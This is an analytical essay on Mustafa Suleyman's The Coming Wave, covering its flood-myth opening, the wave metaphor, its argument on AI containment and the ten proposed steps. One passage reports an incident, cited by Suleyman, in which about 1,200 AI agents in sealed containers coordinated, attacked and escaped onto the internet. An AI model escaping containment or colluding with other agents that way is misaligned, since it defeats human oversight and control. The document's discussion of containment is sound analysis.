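# Flood Myths and the Wave Metaphor in Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave

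## The book and its argument for containment

*The Coming Wave*, by Mustafa Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar, is a 2023 book about artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology, the design and redesign of living things. Suleyman, who has built AI companies since 2010, argues that both technologies will spread around the world as earlier inventions did, a process he calls a wave. He uses "containment" to mean holding them back, and believes that societies must achieve it even though nobody yet knows how. The first chapter begins with flood myths, traditional stories in which a great flood destroys the human world, then turns to the history of technology.

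### The authors and the editions

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, aiming to reproduce human intelligence in software. Google bought the company in 2014 and later made Suleyman a vice president for AI products and policy. By September 2023, when Axios interviewed him (*AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, 2023), he was chief executive of Inflection AI, a start-up he had founded with Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan. Its product was a companionable chatbot called Pi. He was therefore warning about a technology he was himself making, and in chapter 1 he admits to being "biased" about whether any of it matters. He had become chief executive of Microsoft AI by the summer of 2024, when Mitcham and Fuchs (2024) reviewed the book, and he still held the post in November 2026 (Christopher, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO warns against trying to build conscious machines*).

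Bhaskar is a writer and publisher based in Britain who was a consultant writer in residence at DeepMind from 2017 to 2019. The title page credits Suleyman "with Michael Bhaskar", and Mitcham and Fuchs describe Bhaskar's part as assistance. The two share the copyright, however, and the Next Big Idea Club billed them as co-authors when it published their own summary of *The Coming Wave*. The book's first-person narrator is Suleyman, and the anecdotes and forecasts are his.

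The hardback was published in 2023, by The Bodley Head in Britain and Crown in the United States, with the subtitle *Technology, Power, and the Twenty-first Century's Greatest Dilemma*. The 2025 paperback has a new afterword and a new subtitle, *AI, Power, and Our Future*. The new subtitle replaces "Technology" with "AI" and drops the word "Dilemma", although chapter 12 is still called "The Dilemma". In chapter 1 of the paperback, Suleyman still predicts that AI will match people at a great many kinds of task "within the next three years", the same words he used in September 2023.

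### The terms

Most of the book's vocabulary appears in a glossary before the prologue. Suleyman and Bhaskar define a wave as the worldwide diffusion of a generation of technology that has a new general-purpose technology at its centre. A breakthrough that never leaves the laboratory is therefore not a wave. The glossary has no entry for general-purpose technology, a term from economics for a technology, such as electricity, that people use across most of an economy and that makes other inventions possible. According to the Air University review of the book, Suleyman counts 24 such technologies before the present and a 25th under way. Proliferation has no entry either, but as used in chapter 1 it means the spread of a technology to more and more users as it becomes cheaper and easier to use.

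The coming wave is a group of emerging technologies that includes AI, synthetic biology, robotics and quantum computing. Suleyman puts AI and synthetic biology at the centre because, he argues, everything in the human world depends on either intelligence or life, and people are now learning to engineer both.

Containment is the ability to monitor, limit, control, and "potentially even" shut down a technology. The containment problem is technology's tendency to spread widely in waves and to have effects that nobody can predict or control. Suleyman's *FROM THE PAGE* (2025), an excerpt from chapter 3, is mostly about the unpredictable effects rather than the spread. For example, Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and he was horrified that most buyers wanted music. Similarly, refrigerator makers did not intend to create a hole in the ozone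 layer.

Suleyman uses "containment" in stronger and weaker senses. In chapter 3 it includes, in some circumstances, stopping a technology from spreading at all. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), another excerpt from the book, he warns against imagining containment as a "magic box" and prefers the picture of guardrails, though he allows that rogue malware or pathogens might need the box. He told Axios that today's very safe planes are an example of successful containment through strict licensing, yet chapter 1 lists planes among the inventions that became cheaper and spread widely. Planes have guardrails, but nothing stopped their spread, so a reader told that containment is impossible needs to know which sense Suleyman means.

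Containment also has a history in foreign policy. On 22 February 1946 George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, dictated a cable of some 5,000 words to Washington. He described the Soviet Union as expansionist by nature and urged the US government to resist any Soviet attempt to gain influence. This strategy became known as containment and defined American policy for the next forty years. The Yale law professor Scott Shapiro (2023) began his review, *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review*, with Kennan's cable and called the book a warning about "technological expansionism". The parallel has some basis in the book, where Suleyman writes that invention "defaults to expansion". Shapiro also noted that the parallel is limited, because nobody is forcing AI or synthetic biology on anyone, and people adopt them because they want what they offer. Suleyman himself told Axios that he does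 not see technology as a Soviet-style adversary and wants only the same kind of long-range master plan. But such a plan would have no outside enemy, and would have to restrain many of the governments and companies carrying it out.

### The argument in order

The chapter titles follow the argument closely. The first is "Containment Is Not Possible", although in the chapter itself Suleyman writes more cautiously that containing the wave "appears" impossible "from where we stand today". Part I, on the past, contains "Endless Proliferation" and "The Containment Problem". There he looks for societies that deliberately refused a new technology and finds that technologies usually spread.

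In Part II, "The Next Wave", Suleyman explains why he expects AI and synthetic biology to be harder to contain than earlier technologies. Much of his case rests on four features, which he also turns into questions that leaders could ask of any technology. The first is omni-use. The more uses a technology has, the harder it is to contain, so a computer is harder to contain than a nuclear weapon, which has a single purpose. Hyper-evolution is very rapid improvement, which he connects with the movement of work from "atoms toward bits". As the design of materials or drugs shifts into software, progress speeds up and becomes difficult to track. Asymmetry means that something small can do disproportionate damage, as when a swarm of drones takes on a conventional army or a virus, digital or biological, disables a vital system. Autonomy is the capacity to learn or operate without oversight. The less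 a technology needs people to intervene, the more likely they are to lose control of it.

The glossary describes these four features as "unique" to the coming wave, which is too strong because Suleyman's own example of a multi-use technology is the ordinary computer. It is easier to defend the claim that only this wave combines all four, or that it has them to a greater degree. Some of the questions on his list have answers that favour containment. Governments could ban CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, partly because cheaper and safer substitutes existed. Advanced chips need specialised materials, machines and knowledge that only a few places have, and the pool of talent for synthetic-biology start-ups is still small. Suleyman accepts that the limits on chips and talent help "in the near term".

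These features would make control difficult even for people who wanted it. Chapter 8, "Unstoppable Incentives", explains that many do not want it enough, because states compete with one another, companies stand to make enormous profits, and researchers work in an open culture that spreads results quickly. Suleyman therefore thinks regulation is essential but insufficient, since governments that want to rein in AI also want to have the best AI. His example is China, which has imposed wide restrictions on civilian AI but, according to Western defence officials he has talked to, has put no meaningful barriers on military use.

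In Part III, "States of Failure", Suleyman turns to the nation-state, which would have to do most of the containing. He describes a "grand bargain" in which citizens accept the state's monopoly on force and expect order and public services in return. Misinformation, lost jobs, new forms of violence and catastrophic accidents would strain the bargain just when containment required a strong state. The part ends with the dilemma.

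The dilemma is between catastrophe and dystopia. To illustrate catastrophe, Suleyman recalls a seminar shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic at which a professor explained that a machine for printing strands of DNA cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fitted on a bench in a garage. The professor concluded that a single person probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". Suleyman grants that each of the disasters he lists may be unlikely, but argues that even a slim chance of something so large calls for urgent attention. Dystopia could follow if a government frightened by such risks tried to prevent them by watching everyone all the time, which would itself be a disaster.

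Suleyman doubts that states or companies would ever agree to stop developing the technologies, and he also thinks stopping would be dangerous. The world needs new technology to deal with climate change and ageing populations, and stagnant societies, he writes, are "historically unstable and prone to collapse". He names no such society in chapter 1, even though the dilemma depends on this claim. If societies could give up the technologies safely, they would have a way out. He sees only a "narrow path" between openness and closure, and thinks the chance of staying on it shrinks as the tools become cheaper and more powerful.

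Suleyman attributes the lack of alarm among the people in charge to pessimism aversion, the tendency, especially among elites, to dismiss accounts of the future that seem too negative. He once warned a boardroom of technology founders that angry crowds with pitchforks would come for them, and got blank stares. After the seminar on DNA, he went out to dinner with the others and chatted as normal. The idea is believable as a description of gatherings like these, but weaker as a reply to critics. In chapter 1, Suleyman lists several objections, including that change is more gradual than he thinks and that past prophets of doom were wrong, then immediately describes pessimism aversion as an emotional response. That may explain why some people raise the objections, but it does not answer them. He does say, a page earlier, that he would like nothing more than to be proven wrong.

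Part IV begins with chapter 13, "Containment Must Be Possible", and then sets out ten steps, from safety measures in code to international treaties. The two titles can both hold, because "not possible" is an estimate of how things look now, while "must be possible" expresses what is at stake. The last lines of chapter 1 already put them side by side, and the second begins "for all our sakes". An urgent need for containment is not evidence that anyone can achieve it, so that evidence has to come from the ten steps. Suleyman calls them an outline and introduces them by asking whether there is "even a slim chance".

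### Suleyman's statements since publication

Suleyman sounded more hopeful in remarks to Axios in 2023 than in the title of his first chapter. He said that AI and synthetic biology would inevitably proliferate, but that humans would still be able to control AI because the systems depend on physical chips and cables and the internet is "quite a well-policed environment".

In November 2025 Suleyman announced a new team at Microsoft, which he would lead, to build what he calls humanist superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability that always works in the service of people. Fortune (2025) reported that an agreement with OpenAI had previously barred Microsoft from doing its own research on artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people in general ability, and had capped the size of the models it could train. In a section of *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* headed "Containment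 is necessary", Suleyman (2025) explained that to contain a system is to "secure and control" it, and to align it is to make it care enough about humans not to harm them. He wrote that neither task would ever end, since the system would keep improving itself, and that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. He added that nobody he had met had "a reassuring answer" to how this could be done, and he invited readers to rebut him.

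Suleyman's main concern changed between the 2023 book and the 2025 essay. Shapiro observed that the book was about merely smart machines that would give people too much power too quickly, not superintelligent ones. In the essay, Suleyman worries mainly about the machine itself, though he still mentions "bad actors". As in 2023, he recommends favouring narrow systems, built for particular fields such as medical diagnosis, which he expects to pose less severe containment problems.

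Suleyman was also now competing in the race he had described in chapter 8. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating regardless of the consequences would be a "crazy suicide mission". Sceptics in Open's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft's AI Conscience* doubt that such safety pledges can hold under commercial pressure.

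In September 2026, Suleyman again used the word "impossible", but only about one kind of AI. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) called the control of something more intelligent than all of humanity "already an immense challenge", and wrote that controlling an AI that believed it might be conscious, and so entitled to rights, "may well be impossible". He was criticising the AI company Anthropic for training its model Claude on a document that treats the model's moral status as an open question. He also pointed to a recent incident in which roughly 1,200 AI agents, each supposedly sealed in its own container, built a shared message board, coordinated an attack and broke out onto the internet. In these later essays, he therefore argues that containment is extremely hard and that nobody has solved it. He says it may be impossible only for AIs that believe they might be conscious,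 a case that developers could avoid by training their models differently.

Suleyman was still writing of "the coming wave of superintelligence" in November 2025, but in his September 2026 essay he warned of a "synthetic species". Eastern Eye's *AI Could Become a 'New Silicon Species', Says Mustafa Suleyman* (2026) reported a similar phrase the next day. A species is a better image than a wave for machines that might pursue their own goals, since the wave he described in 2023 consisted largely of tools that people used.

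## How the opening moves from flood myths to a law of technology

### The prologue and the chapter title

An AI wrote most of the book's two-page prologue. It answers a question about what "the coming wave of technology" means for humanity, and ranks the arrival of AI and biotechnology with that of fire, the wheel and electricity. It then describes the benefits in one paragraph and the dangers in the next. Suleyman and Bhaskar themselves write that the rest of the book is not by an AI, "although it soon could be".

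The AI's text shows that a machine could write a passable introduction in 2023. It isn't evidence about the wave, because the question already contained the phrase. The text also doesn't mention floods or claim that containment is impossible. It describes the future as "a choice" that depends on decisions over the coming decades, and the only certainty it presents is that the age of advanced technology has come.

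Chapter 1 is much less open, because its title, "Containment Is Not Possible", gives the conclusion before any of the reasons. The first sentence is "Almost every culture has a flood myth", so readers come to the myths already knowing what they should illustrate.

### From water to technology

The chapter begins with four flood stories. In ancient Hindu texts, Manu, the first man, hears that a deluge is coming and is the only survivor. In the Babylonian *Epic of Gilgamesh*, the god Enlil destroys the world. The chapter also mentions Noah's ark and Plato's Atlantis, which an immense torrent washes away. Suleyman and Bhaskar then sum up the stories as "the idea of a giant wave sweeping everything in its path".

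Suleyman turns the floods into a wave here without explaining the change. Rising water can be as deadly as a wave, but it usually gives more warning. In Genesis, rain falls for forty days while springs burst from under the earth, and the waters stay high for 150 days. Almond (2025), in *Ancient Floods and Heroes*, explains that God is undoing creation by letting back in the waters he had separated. The storm in *Gilgamesh* lasts six days and seven nights. Witzel (2010), in *Pan-Gaean Flood myths*, lists other floods that begin with tears, blood or urine, or pour out of a calabash.

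The next paragraph turns to real floods and waves, with the examples of seasonal river floods, the rising of the oceans after the Ice Age, tsunamis and the mile-high wave from the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that the power of these swells has "seared itself into our collective consciousness" and call them "walls of water, unstoppable, uncontrollable, uncontainable". The asteroid struck some 66 million years ago, so no human can remember its wave. The oceans rose too slowly to form a wall of water. Wilson (2024), in *The Great Flood(s)*, puts sea level about 125 metres below today's some 20,000 years ago, with the rise slowing about 6,000 years ago, which averages less than a centimetre a year. He thinks flood myths reflect that rise. Witzel argues that the myths are older than the last Ice Age, so the melting at its end cannot explain them.

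Rivers fit the three adjectives worst. Two sentences later, Suleyman and Bhaskar credit the same waters with irrigating the world's crops, and irrigation is a way of controlling water. According to Wilson, people on active floodplains dug canals and built walls on a scale that no single village could have managed. The city of Liangzhu, near modern Shanghai, depended on canals, dams and levees, but around 2500 BCE storm surges or tsunamis destroyed many of those in the surrounding region. The adjectives therefore describe only the times when people failed to control the water.

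The waves then become "metaphorical", and the examples are empires, religions and bursts of commerce. "Wave" now means both something that rises and falls, as empires and economies do, and something that spreads from a small start, as Christianity and Islam did when they grew from "small ripples" to cover huge stretches of the earth. Only the second meaning fits what Suleyman and Bhaskar go on to say about technology, and they drop the first without comment. They connect these waves to the literal ones by calling them "just as transformative". That may be true, but something can transform the world and still be stoppable. Japan's rulers, for example, suppressed Christianity for more than two centuries.

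Suleyman and Bhaskar extend the wave metaphor from floods to technology, whose rise and spread "has also taken the form of world-changing waves". They then turn the metaphor into a law. Almost every foundational technology, they write, follows "a single, seemingly immutable law" by which it becomes cheaper and easier to use and ends up everywhere. Their evidence on this page is a list of six successful inventions, from pickaxes to planes. But an invention that stayed rare would hardly count as foundational, so the law is close to true by definition. A better test would select inventions by how they looked when they were new, then count how many spread.

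Suleyman and Bhaskar drop the hedges "almost every" and "seemingly" by the end of the next paragraph, where they call expansion "the inherent nature of technology". Just before that, they attribute invention to competing inventors, academics, entrepreneurs and leaders, "each surging forward with their own motivations". This is a different kind of explanation, and a more useful one, because it is about people who might act otherwise.

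About a page later, Suleyman and Bhaskar write that containing the new wave, "that is, controlling, curbing, or even stopping it", appears not to be possible. Except for "curbing", these verbs repeat the book's earlier description of water as uncontainable, uncontrollable and unstoppable. But people cannot stop a tsunami because of its mass and force, whereas on the book's account they cannot stop a technology because it gets cheap and many of them want it. Governments can tax a technology, license its sellers or restrict its parts, and none of these measures has an equivalent for a tsunami. Suleyman and Bhaskar hedge the claim about technology, but readers have already seen the same words applied to water as plain fact.

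### Whether almost every culture has a flood myth

Anthropologists have tested a claim close to the chapter's first sentence. Kluckhohn (1959), in *Recurrent Themes in Myths and Mythmaking*, planned to cover one culture from each of sixty culture areas and completed fifty, spread about evenly over six regions of the world. He found a flood in thirty-four of the fifty mythologies, or 68 per cent, which is well short of "almost every". But he trusted his positive findings much more than his negative ones, because he and a colleague had not searched exhaustively and expected a longer search to turn up more. He also thought that catastrophe in general, including earthquakes, famines and plagues, was probably a universal or near-universal theme. Suleyman and Bhaskar would have had better evidence for that claim, although a famine fits the wave metaphor less well than a flood does.

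Africa accounts for a large part of the gap. The theme was about equally common in the other five regions, but Kluckhohn found only one case south of the Sahara. Frazer (1918), in *Folk-lore in the Old Testament*, had doubted whether anyone had recorded any genuinely native tradition of a great flood in Africa. Missionaries had introduced some of the apparent cases. The missionary Robert Moffat, for example, met a man in southern Africa who said he had the story from his forefathers, but Moffat then discovered that the man had learned it from another missionary, named Schmelen. Frazer also found flood stories much rarer in Europe than in Asia, and absent from eastern, central and northern Asia.

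Later scholars have found flood myths in some regions once thought to lack them. Witzel had claimed that the myth was missing from Africa and Australia, but in 2010, after looking beyond the standard indexes, he withdrew the claim and called the myth universal. Some of his African examples, however, concern a lake or a single village. He also mentions a story, known among the Han Chinese and some forty other ethnic groups, in which a brother and sister repopulate the earth after a flood or another disaster. *At the Origin of Flood Mythologies* (d'Huy, 2021) still describes flood myths as very rare in Africa, but notes that newer research found more of them than expected.

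Almond reports more than three hundred accounts of destructive floods, from every continent except Antarctica. One culture can have several, so the total does not show what share of cultures have any. The evidence supports saying that a great many cultures on every inhabited continent tell flood stories, but not that "almost every" culture does. The book's argument does not depend on the difference, because even a flood myth in every culture would be evidence about floods or storytelling, not about technology.

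Two of the four examples also need correcting. The opening passage calls Manu the "sole survivor", which fits the oldest version of his story but not the later epic. According to Gonzalez, the earliest surviving Sanskrit version is in the *Satapatha-Brâhmana*, a Vedic text on ritual. A fish asks Manu to rear it and promises in return to save him from a flood that will carry away all creatures. Afterwards "Manu alone remained", and a woman rises from the waters only after he offers them butter, sour milk, whey and curds. In the later *Mahabharata Vana Parva*, the survivors are Manu, seven sages and the fish. Frazer adds that in the later versions Manu also takes animals and plants aboard, and remarks that nobody mentions his wife and children.

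Atlantis is a flood myth only in a loose sense. In Plato's *Timaeus*, it is a single island power that sinks into the sea after earthquakes and floods, while Egypt survives and keeps the record. Nobody builds a boat, and humanity does not start again. Wilson groups stories of sunken lands with flood narratives, so including Atlantis is not eccentric. But the Greek myth of Deucalion is a closer match, since he survives a flood with his wife and makes new people out of stones.

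### The sender and the vessel

In most of these stories someone sends the flood, usually for a reason. Kluckhohn found that it was generally a punishment, and Witzel regards retribution as the element that flood myths share around the world. In Genesis, God acts because the earth is full of violence. In another Mesopotamian version, the gods cannot bear the noise that people make. But in *Gilgamesh*, as Almond points out, the gods decide on the flood arbitrarily, and in the oldest Manu story no god sends it. In the *Mahabharata* passage that *Divinities of the Epic Period* reprints, the time is "ripe for purging the world". Suleyman and Bhaskar name Enlil as the destroyer but give no motive for the flood.

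In both of the Near Eastern stories, the god who sends the flood later relents. Almond recounts how the god Ea scolds Enlil after the flood, telling him that he should have punished only the wrongdoers and that wolves, plague or famine would have been enough. Enlil, who had been furious that anyone escaped, then makes the survivor and his wife immortal. In the other story, God promises Noah that he will never again destroy all life by a flood. No god sends the coming wave, but the inventors and leaders of chapter 1 and the states and companies of chapter 8 release technologies for reasons of their own, which laws, treaties or public pressure might change. If Suleyman and Bhaskar had kept the sender in the story, they would have raised the question of who is responsible on the first page.

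Suleyman and Bhaskar also make little use of the boat. They mention "Noah's ark" only as the name of a story, and say that Manu was warned but not what he did about it. In the myths, building the vessel is a large part of the plot. God gives Noah measurements that Almond converts to about 137 metres long, 23 wide and 11.5 high. Uta-napishti, the survivor in *Gilgamesh*, builds a boat an acre square with six decks, and takes aboard his family, animals, and people of every skill and craft. In other stories that Witzel lists, people escape up mountains and trees, or in gourds, jars and hollow trunks. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that the wave leaves the world "remade and reborn", whereas in many of the myths the survivors remake it.

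An ark, however, saves only the people on board and does nothing to contain the flood. It would suit a book about preparing for a disaster that nobody can prevent, and the title of Part IV, "Through the Wave", comes close to that idea. A better comparison for a book about containment is a story in which somebody brings the water under control.

### Gun and Yu

China has such a story, in which the ruler traditionally puts a man named Gun in charge of controlling a great flood. Gun spends nine years trying to dam it and fails, and the ruler banishes or executes him, depending on the version. His son Yu takes over and drains the water instead. In the version by the philosopher Mencius, which Wilson summarises, Yu works for eight years, dredging rivers, clearing channels to the sea and raising dikes along them. He later becomes the first emperor of the Xia dynasty. Mencius treats the flood as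 a part of nature that people had to tame, not as divine punishment.

Big Think's *Why are flood myths so common in stories from ancient cultures* contrasts Yu, who drains the land by his own ingenuity, with Noah and the other boat-builders. It also reports a 2016 study in *Science* that traced Yu's legend to a real flood on the Yellow River in about 1920 BCE. Frazer counted only floods that kill most or all of humanity and found none in China's ancient literature. The story of Yu is not a flood myth by his definition, since the people survive.

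Stories in which someone ends a flood also appear outside China. Witzel mentions Himalayan myths in which a god cuts through the mountains to drain a flooded valley. He also mentions a myth from the Chaco in South America in which a trickster sticks a spear in the ground and leads the water to the sea. Frazer retells a story from the Arctic coast of North America in which a magician calms the flood by throwing his bow and then his earrings into it.

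Gun's dams resemble containment in its strong sense, in which a technology does not spread at all, while Yu's channels are closer to the guardrails that Suleyman prefers in *The Coming Wave*. Even if the law of proliferation holds, it rules out only Gun's method, because Yu accepts that the water will flow and directs it. Yu also built dikes, so barriers are still useful once the water has an outlet.

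This comparison is also only an analogy and proves no more about AI than the flood myths do. Yu could send the floodwater harmlessly to the sea, but there is no harmless place to send an engineered pathogen. He also worked for a single ruler whose authority covered all the rivers.

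## What the wave image does for the containment argument

### Many inventions in one wave

Suleyman and Bhaskar use the wave to treat many inventions as one moving thing. They group AI and synthetic biology with robots, quantum computers, fusion power and nanotechnology, and call them all a "supercluster". They describe the meeting of AI and biology as two waves crashing together into a "superwave".

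The Coming Wave gives good evidence that AI is speeding up biology. In 2018 DeepMind entered its AlphaFold program in a competition to predict the shapes of proteins. In Suleyman's account, it beat 98 established teams and got 25 of 43 difficult targets right, while the runner-up got three. DeepMind later released about 200 million protein structures, compared with 190,000 from all earlier projects combined.

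But technologies that speed each other up do not have to be contained together. A government could make DNA suppliers screen their orders without regulating quantum computers. The parts of the wave also differ in ways that matter for control. A benchtop DNA synthesizer costs as little as $25,000, whereas advanced chips are made in only a few places. Suleyman's policy proposals treat DNA synthesis and chips separately. But when he judges the historical record, he asks whether anyone has ever stopped a whole wave, which is much harder than stopping one product or use.

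### Spread as the default

In their summary of the book, Suleyman and Bhaskar wrote, "Proliferation like this is the default." If spread is the default, it needs no explanation, and anyone who expects restraint has to say where it will come from. The wave image suits this view because moving water keeps going until it meets an obstacle.

In chapter 2, Suleyman and Bhaskar do explain why technology spreads. Demand leads makers to cut costs, and lower costs increase demand. The economist William Nordhaus calculated that the labour that bought 54 minutes of good light in the eighteenth century now buys more than fifty years of it. Cars took longer to become cheap. Carl Benz patented his in 1886, but had sold just 69 by 1893 and 1,709 by 1900. Suleyman and Bhaskar place the turning point at Henry Ford's Model T of 1908, and count some two billion combustion engines today.

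The car was therefore rare for more than twenty years after the patent, until somebody found a way to build it cheaply. A government that wanted to restrict cars in 1900 would have faced a tiny industry with few customers. The example supports the claim that cheap and useful things spread, but not that inventions naturally spread from the start. Suleyman and Bhaskar come close to accepting this when they write that waves seem inevitable because of "demand overwhelming" resistance. This describes a contest between demand and resistance, and governments can weaken the demand.

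### The tsunami

After describing a decade of progress in AI, Suleyman asks, "What if the wave is actually a tsunami?" Later in chapter 1 he tells readers who think all this is far off that it is "as real as the tsunami that comes out of the open blue ocean". In chapter 4 he describes DeepMind's game-playing programs as "something lapping at the shore" and ChatGPT as a sign that the wave is starting to crash.

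Suleyman's figures on the pace of change support urgency better than the tsunami image does. He reports that the computing power used to train the best AI models grew by nine orders of magnitude in less than ten years, and that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $1 billion in 2003 to well under $1,000 by 2022. Changes that fast leave legislators little time. The tsunami image adds suddenness and mass death, but it also suggests the wrong response, since people who see a tsunami coming run for high ground instead of trying to contain it. This wave also came with warning, as Suleyman writes that he had been making his argument behind closed doors for a decade.

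Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), reviewing the book for the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, thought that for many people the flood myths strike "the right note" about threats to human lives and values. They concluded that states would have to cooperate to contain such a danger and give up some of their sovereignty. A flood makes a good case for cooperation because it threatens everyone in its path and no government gains by making it bigger. AI differs in that governments gain by getting ahead in it, which Suleyman gives as a reason they find the technology hard to refuse.

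### Pessimism aversion

The wave image makes people who deny the danger seem not to be looking, because anyone who looks can see a wave on the horizon. Suleyman writes that in technology and policy circles "head-in-the-sand is the default ideology", which he attributes to pessimism aversion. He gives two examples. In the boardroom, the founders answered his warning about pitchforks by saying that economic indicators showed no sign of what he described and that AI would create new demand and jobs. At the seminar on DNA synthesizers, people said that dangerous pathogens were surely difficult to make, and that surely someone could lock down the databases and secure the hardware.

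These replies may have been complacent, but they were arguments. The founders' point about jobs resembles one that the economist David Autor makes, and in chapter 10 Suleyman disagrees with Autor about the evidence without diagnosing him. The remarks at the seminar are close to Suleyman's later advice, which includes screening all DNA synthesis. The difference is that the people in the room assumed the safeguards existed, while Suleyman thinks somebody still has to build them.

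Suleyman also applies the label "pessimism aversion" to people who trust regulation. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman's The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes him calling their view "the classic pessimism-averse answer". In *AI's Wave*, Mitcham and Fuchs doubt that any nation or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development everywhere, and ask whether Suleyman is practising the pessimism aversion he warns against. If the term fits both those who think containment is easy and a man who thinks it barely possible, it cannot show which of them is right.

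### The record of earlier technologies

The case for expecting AI and synthetic biology to spread has to rest on history and on the four features that Suleyman attributes to these technologies. His historical evidence starts with 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, a number he takes from what he calls "one major study". They range from the domestication of plants and animals to electricity and the internet. Seven appeared in the ten thousand years up to 1000 BCE, six between 1700 and 1900, and seven in the last hundred years, and he uses these dates to argue that waves are arriving faster.

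The list cannot show how often new technologies spread because, like the six successful inventions in chapter 1, it leaves out technologies that stayed expensive, lost to a rival or were banned. The apparent acceleration also depends on how finely the researchers divide up recent inventions, which are much better documented than those of the Stone Age.

The failed refusals are more relevant because they involve people who tried to hold a technology back. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment* lists the book's examples as resistance to the printing press, the crossbow, and the flying shuttle used in weaving, along with the general resistance to foreign technology in Tokugawa Japan and in China under the Qianlong emperor. None of these refusals lasted, but they are also the easiest to find because the technologies became famous. A society that successfully refused a technology may have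 left little trace of what it refused.

The Ottoman Empire's resistance to printing is one of the book's main examples, but historians disagree about whether there was a ban. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story that two sultans banned printing to a rumour from early modern Europe. Ottomans adopted the story in the nineteenth century, and twentieth-century historians made it standard. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023) quotes, Schwartz argues that the surviving sources do not support a ban, and that Europeans were looking to explain what they saw as Ottoman inadequacy.

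*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) points out that the Ottomans adopted new military technology quickly but waited almost three centuries to sanction printing in Ottoman Turkish, which was written in Arabic characters. Ibrahim Müteferrika opened the first Turkish-Muslim press in 1727, with the support of Sultan Ahmed III. Titleman's *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History* lists several explanations scholars have offered for the delay, including decrees by the sultans, opposition from scribes, the difficulty of printing Arabic and the lack of a market for printed texts.

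The Ottoman example is awkward for Suleyman whether or not printing was banned. If there was no ban, this is not a case of failed containment, and a very useful technology went largely unused for centuries without anyone having to forbid it. If the restrictions were real, they held for far longer than anyone is now asking for with AI. Three centuries is a failure only over the very long run, and Suleyman himself calls even a short delay to the coming wave "invaluable".

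Suleyman's main exception is nuclear weapons, which he describes as among the most contained technologies in history. He credits the nuclear powers' deliberate policy of non-proliferation and the weapons' cost and complexity. He still considers the problem unsolved, because a terrorist group could get hold of a weapon. He also mentions international limits on chemical and biological weapons, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals, and the Paris Agreement on climate change. He then sets all of these aside as "not containment proper", on the grounds that none has stopped a whole wave of general-purpose technology.

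The exceptions may be more informative than the rule. Nuclear weapons suggest that containment can work where a technology is expensive and difficult to make and the leading powers want to limit it. Advanced chips are expensive and difficult to make for now, unlike cheap DNA synthesizers. The historical record therefore supports only the conclusion that people rarely give up a cheap and widely useful technology permanently. It does not give the odds of containing any particular new technology, and it offers little evidence of how much a society can delay one or make it safer.

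### From "not possible" to "must be possible"

Mitcham and Fuchs estimate that Suleyman spends three-quarters of the book on why containment is not possible. In chapter 13 he qualifies this, writing that he believes containment is not possible "in our current world". With that qualification, the obstacle is present institutions and incentives, which people could change.

Suleyman's water language also changes when he turns to policy. He defines containment partly as the ability to "steer waves", and writes of harnessing and checking the wave. People can't steer a real wave, but they can steer an industry they run, which is what he is describing by this point. He still calls it a wave, but he has dropped most of what made the comparison frightening.

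### The ten steps

In chapter 14, Suleyman sets out ten steps, which he pictures as circles widening from the laboratory to the whole of society. He thinks none would be enough on its own.

| Step | Main proposals | Likely effect on the wave |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | An Apollo-sized research programme for AI and biological safety, and a reliable off switch | Makes systems safer and could shut some down |
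| Audits | Independent checks that safety measures work, checks on who uses AI models, screening of DNA orders | Keeps some dangerous users out |
| Choke points | Controls on scarce inputs such as advanced chips | Slows it |
| Makers | Critics who help to build the technology | Steers it |
| Businesses | Companies that combine profit with a social purpose | Steers it and may slow the race |
| Governments | Licences for the most advanced systems, more expertise inside government, tax reform | Restricts developers and helps people to adapt |
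| Alliances | Treaties and an international AI Audit Authority | Extends the limits across borders |
| Culture | Open reporting of failures and less automatic publication of research | Makes systems safer and slows the spread of some knowledge |
| Movements | Public pressure for containment | Supports the other steps |
| Coherence | Coordination of all the measures | Supports the other steps |

None of these steps would stop the wave as a whole. The off switch would come closest, but it would stop only a particular system, and Suleyman admits that how to build one for such widely distributed technologies is "an open question". The third step would slow the wave. On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and Suleyman takes this as proof that "the wave can be slowed", at least for a while and in some areas. He wants to use the time to test the off switch,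 pass laws and build alliances. He told Axios that governments could apply similar thinking at home to limit who develops the most powerful AI.

Other measures are meant to help people live with the wave. Suleyman notes that the United States taxes labour at an average of 25 per cent but equipment and software at only 5 per cent, and he would shift some of the tax burden from workers to capital so that employers have more reason to keep hiring. This would not contain AI, but it would help people whose jobs are at risk.

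Reviewers mostly doubted that the steps were practical. The Air University review called most of them "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the bureaucracy and expense. Mitcham and Fuchs objected to the Apollo comparison in particular. Borrowing the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty, they argued that an international programme for AI safety would be much more like the second. Suleyman has experienced the difficulty himself. At the Copenhagen climate negotiations in 2009, he helped bring together hundreds of campaign groups and scientists, who were supposed to present a common position to 192 countries but could not agree on anything.

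Suleyman also concedes that there is no functioning "we" that could fix the problems technology creates, and answers, "let's build one". In a flood story the "we" is easy to identify because it is everyone in the path of the water. With AI it would have to include companies and governments that are racing each other.

### Whether "containment" changes its meaning

In *The Coming Wave book review*, Gregory argues that Suleyman rejects containment at the start and recommends it at the end only because the word changes meaning. Gregory reads it as first meaning the complete removal of a technology and later something much closer to regulation. He adds that regulation has often worked, citing guns, cars, chemical weapons, electrical installations, swords and crossbows, and he calls Suleyman's own historical examples "cherry-picked".

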